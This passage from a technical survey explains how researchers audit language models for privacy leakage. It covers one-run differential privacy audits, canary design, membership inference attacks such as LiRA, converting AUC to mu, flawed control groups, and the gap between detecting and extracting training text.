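Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Auditing f-Differential Privacy in One Run*, reduce this loss by testing the whole trade-off curve instead of one (ε, δ) pair. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a version of the game in which the auditor groups the canaries into small sets, trains on one random member of each set, and guesses which member it used.

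In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) use the scores directly instead of turning them into guesses. They compute each canary's score by summing the noisy gradients along that canary's weight over all T training steps and dividing by √T. With C = 1, an absent canary's score is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and including the canary in the data raises the mean by q√T. In their CIFAR-10 run, with 2,500 steps, q = 0.082 and σ = 2.62, the two groups' means should be about 1.56 standard deviations apart. They fit a normal distribution to each group's scores, then report the smallest ε implied by any plausible pair of distributions.

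The table gives the bounds Agrawal and colleagues obtained with each method for a run with a proved ε of 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The mu column comes from the usual conversion formula.

| Method | Assumption about the canaries | ε at least | mu at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses tested against (ε, δ) | Independent coins, any interaction in training | 3.3 | 0.79 |
| Guesses tested against the whole curve | Independent coins, any interaction in training | 4.7 | 1.06 |
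| Normal distributions fitted to scores | Scores are independent draws from two normal distributions | 6.7 | 1.43 |
| Proved limit | none | 8.0 | 1.67 |

The method with the strongest assumption gives the estimate closest to the proved value. Agrawal and colleagues checked part of that assumption by comparing the scores of canaries left out of training with pure noise. The scores matched the noise except in the extreme tails, where there were few scores. But a δ of 10⁻⁵ concerns events too rare to show up among 5,000 canaries. For those events the estimate relies on the fitted normal distribution, so a fault that exposed one record in 100,000 would probably go unnoticed.

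Xiang and colleagues report lower bounds that, with enough canaries, reach the proved value for plain Gaussian noise. They also test the whole trade-off curve and compare the accuracy of the guesses the auditor keeps with the accuracy expected of the most confident guesses under the claimed guarantee. Their confidence calculation relies on a theorem that canaries sharing a run can never produce a given number of right guesses more often than independent tests with the same trade-off curve.

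That can't be true of every algorithm. For example, an algorithm could publish an answer for each coin that is right with probability 73 per cent in 80 per cent of runs, and publish random answers in the other runs. For any single canary this algorithm is 1-GDP. Independent tests at mu = 1 would get at least 70 per cent of 10,000 guesses right only about 3 per cent of the time, but this algorithm does so in 80 per cent of its runs, so an audit based on the theorem would usually reject the true claim that it is 1-GDP. The method is still reasonable for canaries that each use a different weight, because DP-SGD adds independent noise to every weight. It then relies on an assumption of independence, as the method of Agrawal and colleagues does.

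*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) treats one-run audits as valid but suggests that, unlike many-run audits, they don't in general approach the true value as the auditor adds canaries. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) works out when one run can be enough. According to Xiang and colleagues, its tight results hold only if the guesses are independent.

With black-box access, an auditor sees at most the final model's outputs, as most real attackers do. *UniAud* (2025) reports that one-run audits are much looser with black-box access than with white-box access, and that dependencies among the test records weaken the audits further. A black-box auditor can't insert a gradient directly, so the text of the test records matters a great deal.

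### Choosing canaries for a language model

In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten models with up to three billion weights on PersonaChat, a collection of conversations in which people describe themselves. Each canary was an opening from the test data followed by a secret, usually one token long. The model saw each canary about once. The attack classified every canary with a low enough loss as present in the training data.

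Earlier audits used random tokens as secrets. Panda and colleagues compared these with rarer and stranger ones. The results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, are below, with each TPR converted to mu.

| Secret | TPR at 1% FPR | Estimated mu |
|---|---|---|
| Random token | 4.2% | 0.60 |
| Token the model thinks least likely | 7.2% | 0.87 |
| One of the rarest tokens in the data | 15.0% | 1.29 |
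| Token that rarely follows the one before it | 19.2% | 1.46 |
| New token that appears nowhere else | 49.6% | 2.32 |

The training method was the same in every row. An auditor who used random tokens would have estimated mu at 0.6 for a method that exposed other records almost four times as much. With 500 canaries in each group, the lower bound on mu from random tokens would be only about 0.05, even if the canaries were independent trials. A new token stands out because no earlier training has adjusted the weights that represent it.

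New tokens do not always give the highest TPR. On Llama 3.2 1B they gave 28.2 per cent, compared with 52.4 per cent for unusual pairs of tokens. Raising the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ nearly doubled the TPR for new tokens, to 54.6 per cent, and made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

These models learned only from the secret at the end of each canary. In another experiment, Panda and colleagues trained on the whole sequence, as developers do in pretraining. The TPR for new tokens on Qwen2.5-0.5B fell to 13.2 per cent, which corresponds to a mu of 1.2. With random tokens, the attack did no better than chance.

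### A language model trained with differential privacy

Panda and colleagues then used the method of Steinke and colleagues to audit models they had fine-tuned with ε = 4, which corresponds to a mu of 0.92 at δ = 10⁻⁵. They made 1,000 canaries, inserted half into the training data, and made 100 guesses about which were included, using only the final model's probabilities. On a small GPT-2 model, new-token canaries gave lower bounds on ε between 0.74 and 1.24 at 95 per cent confidence, depending on the dataset and how much of the model they trained. Random-token canaries gave lower bounds of at most 0.13.

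The best of these new-token results implies a mu of at least 0.33, about a third of the proved value. This was the first audit using only the finished model from a single training run to detect any leakage from a language model trained on real data with a realistic privacy guarantee. For comparison, Panda and colleagues cite a black-box bound of about 1.3 that Steinke and colleagues obtained for an image classifier with the same ε.

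The conditions were favourable to the auditor. With 1,000 steps and a sampling rate of 10 per cent, the model saw each included canary about 100 times. Panda and colleagues also tried less favourable conditions on PersonaChat, where the bound with new tokens had been 0.84:

| Change to the audit | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Openings taken from real text instead of random tokens | 0.63 |
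| Sampling rate of 1% instead of 10% | 0.43 |
| Only 10 steps, so that the model saw each canary about once | 0 |
| Training on the whole canary instead of only the secret | 0 |

The proved guarantee was ε = 4 in every row. Pretraining usually combines the conditions in the last two rows, since a model sees most sequences only a few times and learns from every token. A bound of zero in pretraining would be uninformative, because the audit found nothing under either condition alone.

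The small number of guesses also limited the audit. If all 100 had been right, the lower bound on ε would have been 2.99 at 99 per cent confidence. The audit therefore couldn't have refuted the claim that ε was 4, even if the software had added no noise. Refuting it at 95 per cent confidence would take at least 166 guesses, all correct.

### Repeated canaries in a fine-tuned Gemma model

Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, looked for canaries that a model would memorise easily but that still resembled private text. They prompted the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 12B to invent emails from an energy company, and raised the sampling temperature to make unlikely words more common. At a temperature of 0.8 the emails read normally, and at 3 they were a jumble of words and scripts. Because the emails contain nobody's data,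 an auditor can read them and repeat them in the training data without exposing anyone.

They made 6,000 canaries of each kind and put a random 3,000 into the Enron emails, repeating each one 1, 3, 10 or 30 times. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on the result with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. A canary's score was the rise in its log-probability between the original model and the fine-tuned one. Their estimate is the largest value, over many thresholds, of

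|Φ⁻¹((present canaries above the threshold + ½)/3,001) − Φ⁻¹((absent canaries above it + ½)/3,001)|.

The added halves keep the estimate finite, with a maximum of 7.17 when the attack separates the two groups perfectly. Mitchell and colleagues skip thresholds with fewer than 30 canaries on either side, where chance affects the estimate most. Taking the largest value across the remaining thresholds still pushes the estimate up, so even canaries that left no trace would typically give a mu between 0.1 and 0.3. The 95 per cent intervals come from recalculating mu on random resamples of the scores. This treats the canaries as independent, which nobody has proved for canaries that share a training run.

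Without differential privacy and with ten copies of each canary, the attack perfectly separated the highest-temperature emails used in training from those held out, so the estimate of mu reached its ceiling. Completely random tokens gave a much weaker signal unless the auditor repeated them 30 times. The best temperature depended on how much the model could learn. On Gemma 3 1B with ten copies, it was 1 or below for the smallest LoRA matrices and 2 for the largest.

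Mitchell and colleagues also tested extraction by giving the model 50 tokens of a canary and asking for the next ten. Emails generated at temperatures between 0.8 and 1.5 were the easiest to extract. A canary that is excellent for detecting membership can therefore be a poor test of whether an attacker could recover the text.

An estimate of mu from repeated canaries applies to the whole group of copies. By the group rule, an estimate of 2 from ten copies is consistent with a mu of 0.2 for a single record. This matters when an auditor compares the estimate with a published guarantee.

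### Leakage through synthetic emails

Some organisations keep the fine-tuned model secret and release only text it has generated. To audit this kind of release, Mitchell and colleagues had the fine-tuned model write 100,000 emails. They trained a fresh copy of Gemma 3 12B on those emails and checked whether the new model favoured the original canaries. By the post-processing property, the emails can't reveal more about a record than the fine-tuned model does, but the attack might miss much of what they do reveal.

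An older attack, which counts pairs of neighbouring tokens in the synthetic text, gave estimates of at most 0.27, and most of these could be due to chance. The new attack did much better. The last column of the table converts the TPR at 1 per cent FPR to mu.

| Canary, ten copies each | Estimated mu (best threshold) | TPR at 1% FPR | mu at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented email, temperature 2 | 2.50 | 32.7% | 1.88 |
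| Invented email, temperature 0.8 | 1.87 | 17.2% | 1.38 |
| Real Enron email | 1.45 | 12.3% | 1.17 |
| Random tokens | 0.61 | 2.4% | 0.35 |

Releasing only the synthetic emails gave considerably more protection than releasing the model, but it was still far from complete. With three copies of each canary instead of ten, the estimates fell to between 0.26 and 0.70.

Mitchell and colleagues' estimates of mu vary more across thresholds than the earlier work they cite suggests. For the emails written at temperature 2, the estimate is 1.65 at an FPR of 10 per cent, 1.88 at 1 per cent and 2.50 at the best threshold. A single Gaussian curve doesn't fit these scores well, perhaps because some canaries leave much stronger traces than others. The estimate of 2.50 overstates the attack's success at ordinary thresholds.

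### A very small amount of noise

Mitchell and colleagues tested differential privacy on Gemma 3 1B, with one copy of each canary and a noise multiplier of only 1/256. The proved mu was about 13,000 if a canary could enter every batch, or about 572 if it entered five batches, and both values are too large to limit an attacker in practice.

Even so, most of the canaries were hard to detect. Only invented emails gave estimates of mu above 1.35, the value at which an attack can reach a TPR of 75 per cent with an FPR of 25 per cent. When training stopped at about half the number of steps, the tiny amount of noise clearly weakened the attack compared with clipping alone.

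The estimates were hundreds of times smaller than the proved mu. Some of that gap may be real protection, since ordinary text doesn't produce the worst-case gradients that the proof allows for. Some of it arises because the attack uses only the final model. The audit can't measure how much each contributes. An auditor who had used only the older kinds of canary would have found no worrying leakage from a training run with practically no formal guarantee.

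### What an audit can refute

If a valid lower bound on mu is higher than the mu a developer claims, the claim is wrong, apart from the small chance of error the confidence level allows. Agrawal and colleagues tested this by adding bugs to DP-SGD software while still claiming ε = 8. The last three columns give the lower bounds on ε from the methods compared earlier.

| Planted mistake | True ε | Guesses, (ε, δ) | Guesses, whole curve | Fitted normal distributions |
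|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for half the actual clipping limit | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many steps as the accounting assumed | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Twice the sampling rate the accounting assumed | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

Only a bound above 8 exposes a mistake. The fitted distributions exposed all three mistakes, the whole-curve method exposed two, and the original one-run method exposed none. A developer who used only the original method would have seen a bound of 5.5 and might have taken it as support for the claim, although the true ε was 22.

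A low estimate of mu may mean that the algorithm leaks little, or that the canaries were too ordinary, the attack's score was poor or the guesses were too few, so it can't prove that training is safe. An audit also tests only the records and dataset the auditor chose, while mu covers all records and datasets. Mitchell and colleagues describe low measured leakage as necessary but often insufficient for calling a model private, and recommend using DP-SGD as well.

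Small values of mu are especially hard to check. With 3,000 canaries in each group, the margin of error from chance alone is about 0.06 at the most favourable threshold. VaultGemma's central-limit estimate of mu is 0.047 for one sequence, so even with a perfect attack, an audit of that size couldn't distinguish it from zero or from a value twice as high.

More canaries would narrow the margin, but they would also replace more of the real training data. Ten copies of each canary replaced 6.4 per cent of the Enron emails. The auditor also has to toss the coins before training starts, so an outsider who has only the released weights can't run this kind of audit.

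## Whether an estimated mu measures memorisation of real training text

Most developers train large language models without differential privacy, so an audit has no proved mu to check. Unlike DP-SGD, ordinary training doesn't clip each record's gradient separately or add noise. Only the starting weights and the order of the data are random, and for any fixed choice of both, adding a record nearly always changes the final weights a little. An attacker with unlimited computing power who knew all the other records could therefore rerun the training with every possible seed, with and without the target record, and see which runs produced the model's weights. So in general, no finite mu holds for ordinary training.

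Auditors estimate mu for these models anyway. Mitchell and colleagues did so for most of their Gemma models, as a measure of memorisation. The estimate means that one particular attack separated a group of trained-on records from a group of left-out records about as well as anyone could separate draws from N(mu,1) and N(0,1). If the groups were comparable, a high value shows that the model retained something about those records. A low value is harder to interpret, although it is the one a developer would like to publish. To conclude from it that the model has memorised little of its training text, we need four premises:

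1. The attack picks up most of what the model reveals about membership.
2. The average record is a fair guide to the most exposed ones.
3. Members and non-members differ only in whether the model trained on them.
4. Text that is hard to detect is also hard to extract.

### How strong the attack is

Many attacks on pretrained language models do little better than guessing, either because the models leak little or because the attacks are poor. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, tried to find out which by running LiRA at a larger scale than anyone had before. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to one billion weights, on web text from the C4 dataset. In each experiment they fixed a pool of texts and trained every model on a random half of it. Most attacks used 128 of these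 as reference (or shadow) models, 64 trained with the text in question and 64 without it.

They report the AUC, the chance that a random member outscores a random non-member. Suppose members' scores come from N(mu,1) and non-members' scores from N(0,1). The difference between one of each is normal with mean mu and variance 2, so the chance that it is positive is

AUC = Φ(mu/√2), or equivalently mu = √2·Φ⁻¹(AUC).

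An AUC of 0.5 corresponds to a mu of 0, and an AUC of 0.7 to a mu of 0.74. The table applies this conversion to models trained with a standard recipe of about 20 tokens per weight in a single pass through the data.

| Weights in the model | AUC | Estimated mu |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 | 0.33 |
| 85 million | 0.699 | 0.74 |
| 140 million | 0.678 | 0.65 |
| 302 million | 0.689 | 0.70 |
| 489 million | 0.547 | 0.17 |
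| 604 million | 0.654 | 0.56 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 | 0.19 |

None of the models reached an AUC of 0.7. Dong and colleagues call a mu of 0.5 reasonably private, so three of these models would count as reasonably private by that standard, although they were trained without privacy protection.

The conversion also assumes a Gaussian curve, which fits these attacks badly at low false positive rates. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored highest for the 140-million-weight model, 713 were members. If LiRA ranked the whole pool of about 14 million texts, a Gaussian curve with a mu of 0.65 would have put about 940 members in the top 1,000, and the actual count implies a mu of 0.22 at that threshold. In another experiment, a second pass through the data raised the AUC from 0.628 to 0.744 without noticeably raising the true positive rate at low false positive rates.

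Adding reference models would hardly help LiRA, since doubling the number trained on each text from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2 per cent. But a better attack might have found more, because LiRA uses only a single loss from each model and may discard useful evidence. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) questions the assumptions that standard attacks make about text, and describes adapted attacks that give strong audits with few shadow models.

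There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. In *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing*, Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025) consider an attacker who learns about the population only from reference records, a sample of records outside the training set. They prove that a successful attack on an algorithm that publishes the average of n records plus noise can require on the order of n + n²ρ² reference records, where ρ is the size of the noise relative to the natural spread of the data. For 10,000 training records and a ρ of 0.1, that is about a million. Known attacks use roughly as many reference records as there are training records, mostly to set a threshold, so more data would not improve them.

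The attacker needs the extra records to learn how the different measurements vary together, so one who already knows this needs only a small sample. Haghifam and colleagues warn that existing audits may therefore underestimate the risk when information about the population is easy to get, as it is for web text. Their theorem concerns averages, and nobody has shown that LiRA misses this much when applied to a language model. A low estimate from LiRA is still much better evidence than one from a simple loss threshold, but it doesn't rule out that another attack would do better.

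### What an average hides

The AUC averages over all the records in a test. Suppose one record in 100 leaves such a strong trace that its own mu is 5, while the other 99 leave none. In a training set of ten million texts, 100,000 would then be almost completely exposed. Yet the AUC would be 0.505, which gives an estimated mu of only 0.02. Measuring at a low FPR gives a higher estimate, but one still far below 5. At an FPR of 0.1 per cent, the attack has a TPR of about 1.1 per cent, which gives a mu of 0.79.

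Hayes and colleagues also found that real texts differed in how easy they were to detect. Texts processed near the end of training were easier to detect, presumably because the model had partly forgotten the earlier ones. The most detectable texts also tended to be longer and to contain more unusual words. Among texts in the same batch, LiRA's chance of detecting a member could vary by more than 15 per cent.

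A text's exposure also changed from one training run to the next. When Hayes and colleagues retrained the target model with a different seed, the order of the batches changed, and LiRA's prediction for the same text often changed too. Even at moderate FPRs, they could not distinguish many of these predictions from coin flips. An attack can thus beat guessing on average while its prediction about any one text is nearly worthless. Someone like Alice, who cares about one post in one released model, learns very little from the average, because her post might have been in the last batch.

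An auditor with the same reference models could estimate a separate mu for each text by dividing the gap between its average losses in the two groups of models by the spread of its losses within each group. With 64 models in each group, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.18. Even if every true mu were zero, the largest estimate across 14 million texts would be close to 1 by chance. The auditor would need to train new models to check the texts with the highest estimates.

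Canaries avoid this search because the auditor makes them unusual on purpose, although the wrong kind of canary will still miss the worst case.

### Control groups that differ from the training text

Hayes and colleagues trained the models themselves, so they could choose at random which texts to train on. Someone testing a released model needs text that the developer can't have used, usually because it was published after the training data ended. WikiMIA, a popular test set, treats Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. An attack can then succeed by using mentions of recent events to tell the two groups apart.

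*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) examines this problem with classifiers that never query a model. These blind classifiers reliably separate members from non-members in common test sets, and the paper concludes that evaluations based on those test sets can't be trusted. Most of the blind classifiers in the table below use only the words a text contains. The last column gives the mu that an auditor would calculate from each classifier's AUC.

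| Test set | AUC of best attack on a model | AUC of blind classifier | mu implied by blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 0.84 | 0.99 | 3.3 |
| Project Gutenberg books | 0.86 | 0.96 | 2.5 |
| BookMIA | 0.88 | 0.91 | 1.9 |
| WikiMIA-Hard | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.3 |

A mu of 3.3 would normally mean that training offered practically no privacy, but this one comes from a procedure that did not use the model. Attacks that do use a model may have gained some information from it, but the first three test sets can't show how much.

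*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) introduces WikiMIA-Hard, an attempt to fix the problem. The dataset pairs two versions of the same Wikipedia summary, similar in length, one from the end of 2016 and one from 2024 or later. The blind classifier does much worse on these pairs, and the best attack on a model does slightly better than the blind classifier.

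Hallinan and colleagues' own attack needs only a model's replies. It prompts the model with the opening of a document, collects several continuations, and counts the word sequences they share with the real continuation. They also used the original WikiMIA, despite its known mismatch in dates, because few other test sets work for closed models. The attack worked less well on newer OpenAI models such as GPT-4o, which they took as a sign of improving privacy protection. However, training a chat model not to recite documents can produce the same result, and may leave the memorised text in the weights.

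Mismatched dates usually make an estimate of mu too high, but other faults in the member and non-member groups make it too low. Underestimates matter more when a developer cites a low estimate as reassurance. If the non-members include near-copies of training text, the model gives them high scores too. Some of the supposed members may never have been in the training data. This can happen when some researchers compare texts from just before and just after a model's cutoff date to reduce the gap in dates, because the developer may have collected the source of those texts a year earlier. If the true mu were 2 and only half of the supposed members had been in the data, the AUC would be 0.71 and the estimated mu only 0.79.

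Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, consider an author who wants to convince a judge that a company trained a model on a particular text. The author has to show that their membership inference test has a low false positive rate, meaning that it would rarely give a positive result for a model trained on the same data without that text. Measuring this rate would require retraining the model many times without the text, but nobody outside the company knows the rest of the data, and the retraining would cost too much anyway.

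Testing other texts on the same model doesn't measure the false positive rate for the target text. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, models trained without the target text have a low loss on it half the time, because of randomness in training, but always have a high loss on other unseen texts. Using those other texts as controls would give an estimated false positive rate of zero, when the real rate is 50 per cent.

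Unpublished drafts are a better control group, but they can fail too. Suppose J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random, and Leo Osborne was just as likely as Harry Potter. A developer trains a model on the web but removes every passage of her books. The model will still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version of the text than to the Leo Osborne version, because it was trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopaedia articles about the books. Publishing the book changed the other records, so removing the book doesn't recreate the data that would exist if Rowling had chosen the other name.

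Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to include random data in what is published. For example, a news site could hide a random nine-digit number in the code of each article's page, where no reader would copy it. If the model never trained on the number, its losses can't depend on which number the site drew. The chance that the real number is among the k with the lowest loss, out of N possible numbers, is then at most k/N. To claim a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the site has to show that its number ranks in the lowest 1 per cent by loss. The test requires no retraining and no knowledge of the other training data. Zhang and colleagues also accept as evidence watermarks and the extraction of long passages that a model is very unlikely to produce by chance.

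Their argument rules out most membership tests by outsiders, but not audits by a developer who assigns records at random before training. Researchers can also use models whose random split between training and test data has been published. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues construct a benchmark in response to these control-group problems.

### Text that is detectable but not extractable, and the reverse

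Hayes and colleagues compared membership inference with extraction on the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores. They prompted the 140-million-weight model with the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated the probability that it would generate the next 50. The most extractable member had a probability of 0.67 per cent, so an attacker would need about 340 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of generating those tokens. For most of the texts, members and non-members alike, the probability was below one in 10⁴³. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between a text's membership score and how easily they could extract it.

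Membership inference depends on how much training changed a text's probability, whereas extraction depends on how high the probability ended up. Suppose training on a passage raises its probability from 10⁻⁶⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰. If the probability varies little between training runs, an attacker can easily detect that the passage was used but will never see the model produce it. The opposite is true of a widely copied software licence, which is easy to extract even though an attacker can't tell whether any particular copy was in the training data.

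The experiment covered only texts with high membership scores, in a small model that had seen each text once. Larger models memorise more, so the two attacks might agree more often on them. But when Mitchell and colleagues audited the much larger Gemma 3 12B, the easiest canaries to detect were not the easiest to extract either.

Text can be extractable from a model even when membership inference is weak. The Pythia models have a known split between training and test data, and most current attacks do little better than guessing when the two groups are properly matched. Yet Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues could extract up to 9 per cent of a sample of Enron training emails from Pythia 2.8B if they allowed unlimited attempts. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of the sequences that Cooper and colleagues sampled from Books3, but it could reproduce nearly all of one *Harry Potter*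 book. A membership test on random sequences could easily have missed this.

The problem also affects models whose weights aren't public. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting entire books, nearly word for word, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results show that a company's model can contain whole books that no average over its training data would reveal. They don't show how common this is, because the researchers mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorised.

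These cases don't contradict the extraction inequality, which limits extraction by the *true* mu. If a passage had a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of appearing without its record and appears half the time with it, mu for that record must be at least 7.9. If an audit of the same model gives a low estimate, then the attack was weak, the average hid the passage, the control group was faulty, or the model learned the passage from copies in other records. In the last case, the passage was already likely to appear without any single copy, so a low mu for one record doesn't limit extraction of the text. A low true mu for the whole set of records containing a passage would be good evidence against memorisation, but an audit only estimates mu, usually for single records.

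### Where the estimate is still useful

The best argument for estimating mu is that it puts very different training runs on one scale. When Hayes and colleagues trained a model with 140 million weights for ten passes through its data, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last, which corresponds to a rise in mu from 0.26 to 1.18. A developer could track mu across checkpoints and stop training before it got too high. Extraction counts would be much less sensitive, since a model can reveal a good deal about membership before it can reproduce any training text.

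The scale also works for fine-tuning methods. Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on ten copies of each canary. When they trained all the weights, the attack perfectly identified even canaries made of completely random tokens. With the smallest LoRA matrices, the model mainly memorised canaries close to the text it would have written anyway. Canaries written by the 1B model also worked perfectly in an audit of the 12B model, so auditors may be able to use the same canaries to compare several models. But these two models share a tokeniser and pretraining data, so canaries from an unrelated model might not work as well.

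An auditor can also repeat canaries to imitate duplicated documents. Plotting the estimated mu against the number of copies would show roughly how many times a document can be repeated before the estimate gets too high. The developer could then look for real documents that appear more often than that.

These comparisons hold up fairly well against the four objections. If two runs use the same canaries, the same attack and a random control group, the weakness of the attack affects both. The ranking can still depend on the canaries, so an auditor should use several kinds. The comparison also cannot rank two runs that both reach the highest value the test can give.

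A high estimate of mu from a randomised test shows that the model retained something about the canaries, even if the attack wasn't the best possible or the canaries weren't typical records. A low estimate doesn't justify calling a model free of memorised text. Estimates from studies with different canaries or control groups aren't comparable.

A developer making a claim about real training text should therefore measure extraction directly. The test should sample from every data source, give extra weight to repeated documents, and use several prompt lengths and many attempts per prompt. Running the same test on comparable text left out of training gives the baseline. The developer should count near-verbatim matches as well as exact ones, because one changed comma makes an exact match fail.

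If the worry is that attackers will generate text from the model and use membership scores to pick out real training data, the auditor should test the attack in that setting. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, do this for several attacks and compare the results with those from ordinary benchmarks. This task differs from the usual test because the model generated all the candidates, so they tend to be text to which it assigns a high probability.

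Counterfactual scores fill the remaining gap because they also detect learning that falls short of recitation. The auditor can compute them from the reference models already trained for LiRA, by comparing the average score of the 64 models trained with a text to that of the 64 trained without it. Training a frontier model 128 times would cost too much, so the developer would have to use smaller models trained on the same data. These would probably understate the problem, because when Hayes and colleagues kept the dataset fixed at about 8.3 million texts, the attack's TPR rose steadily with model size.
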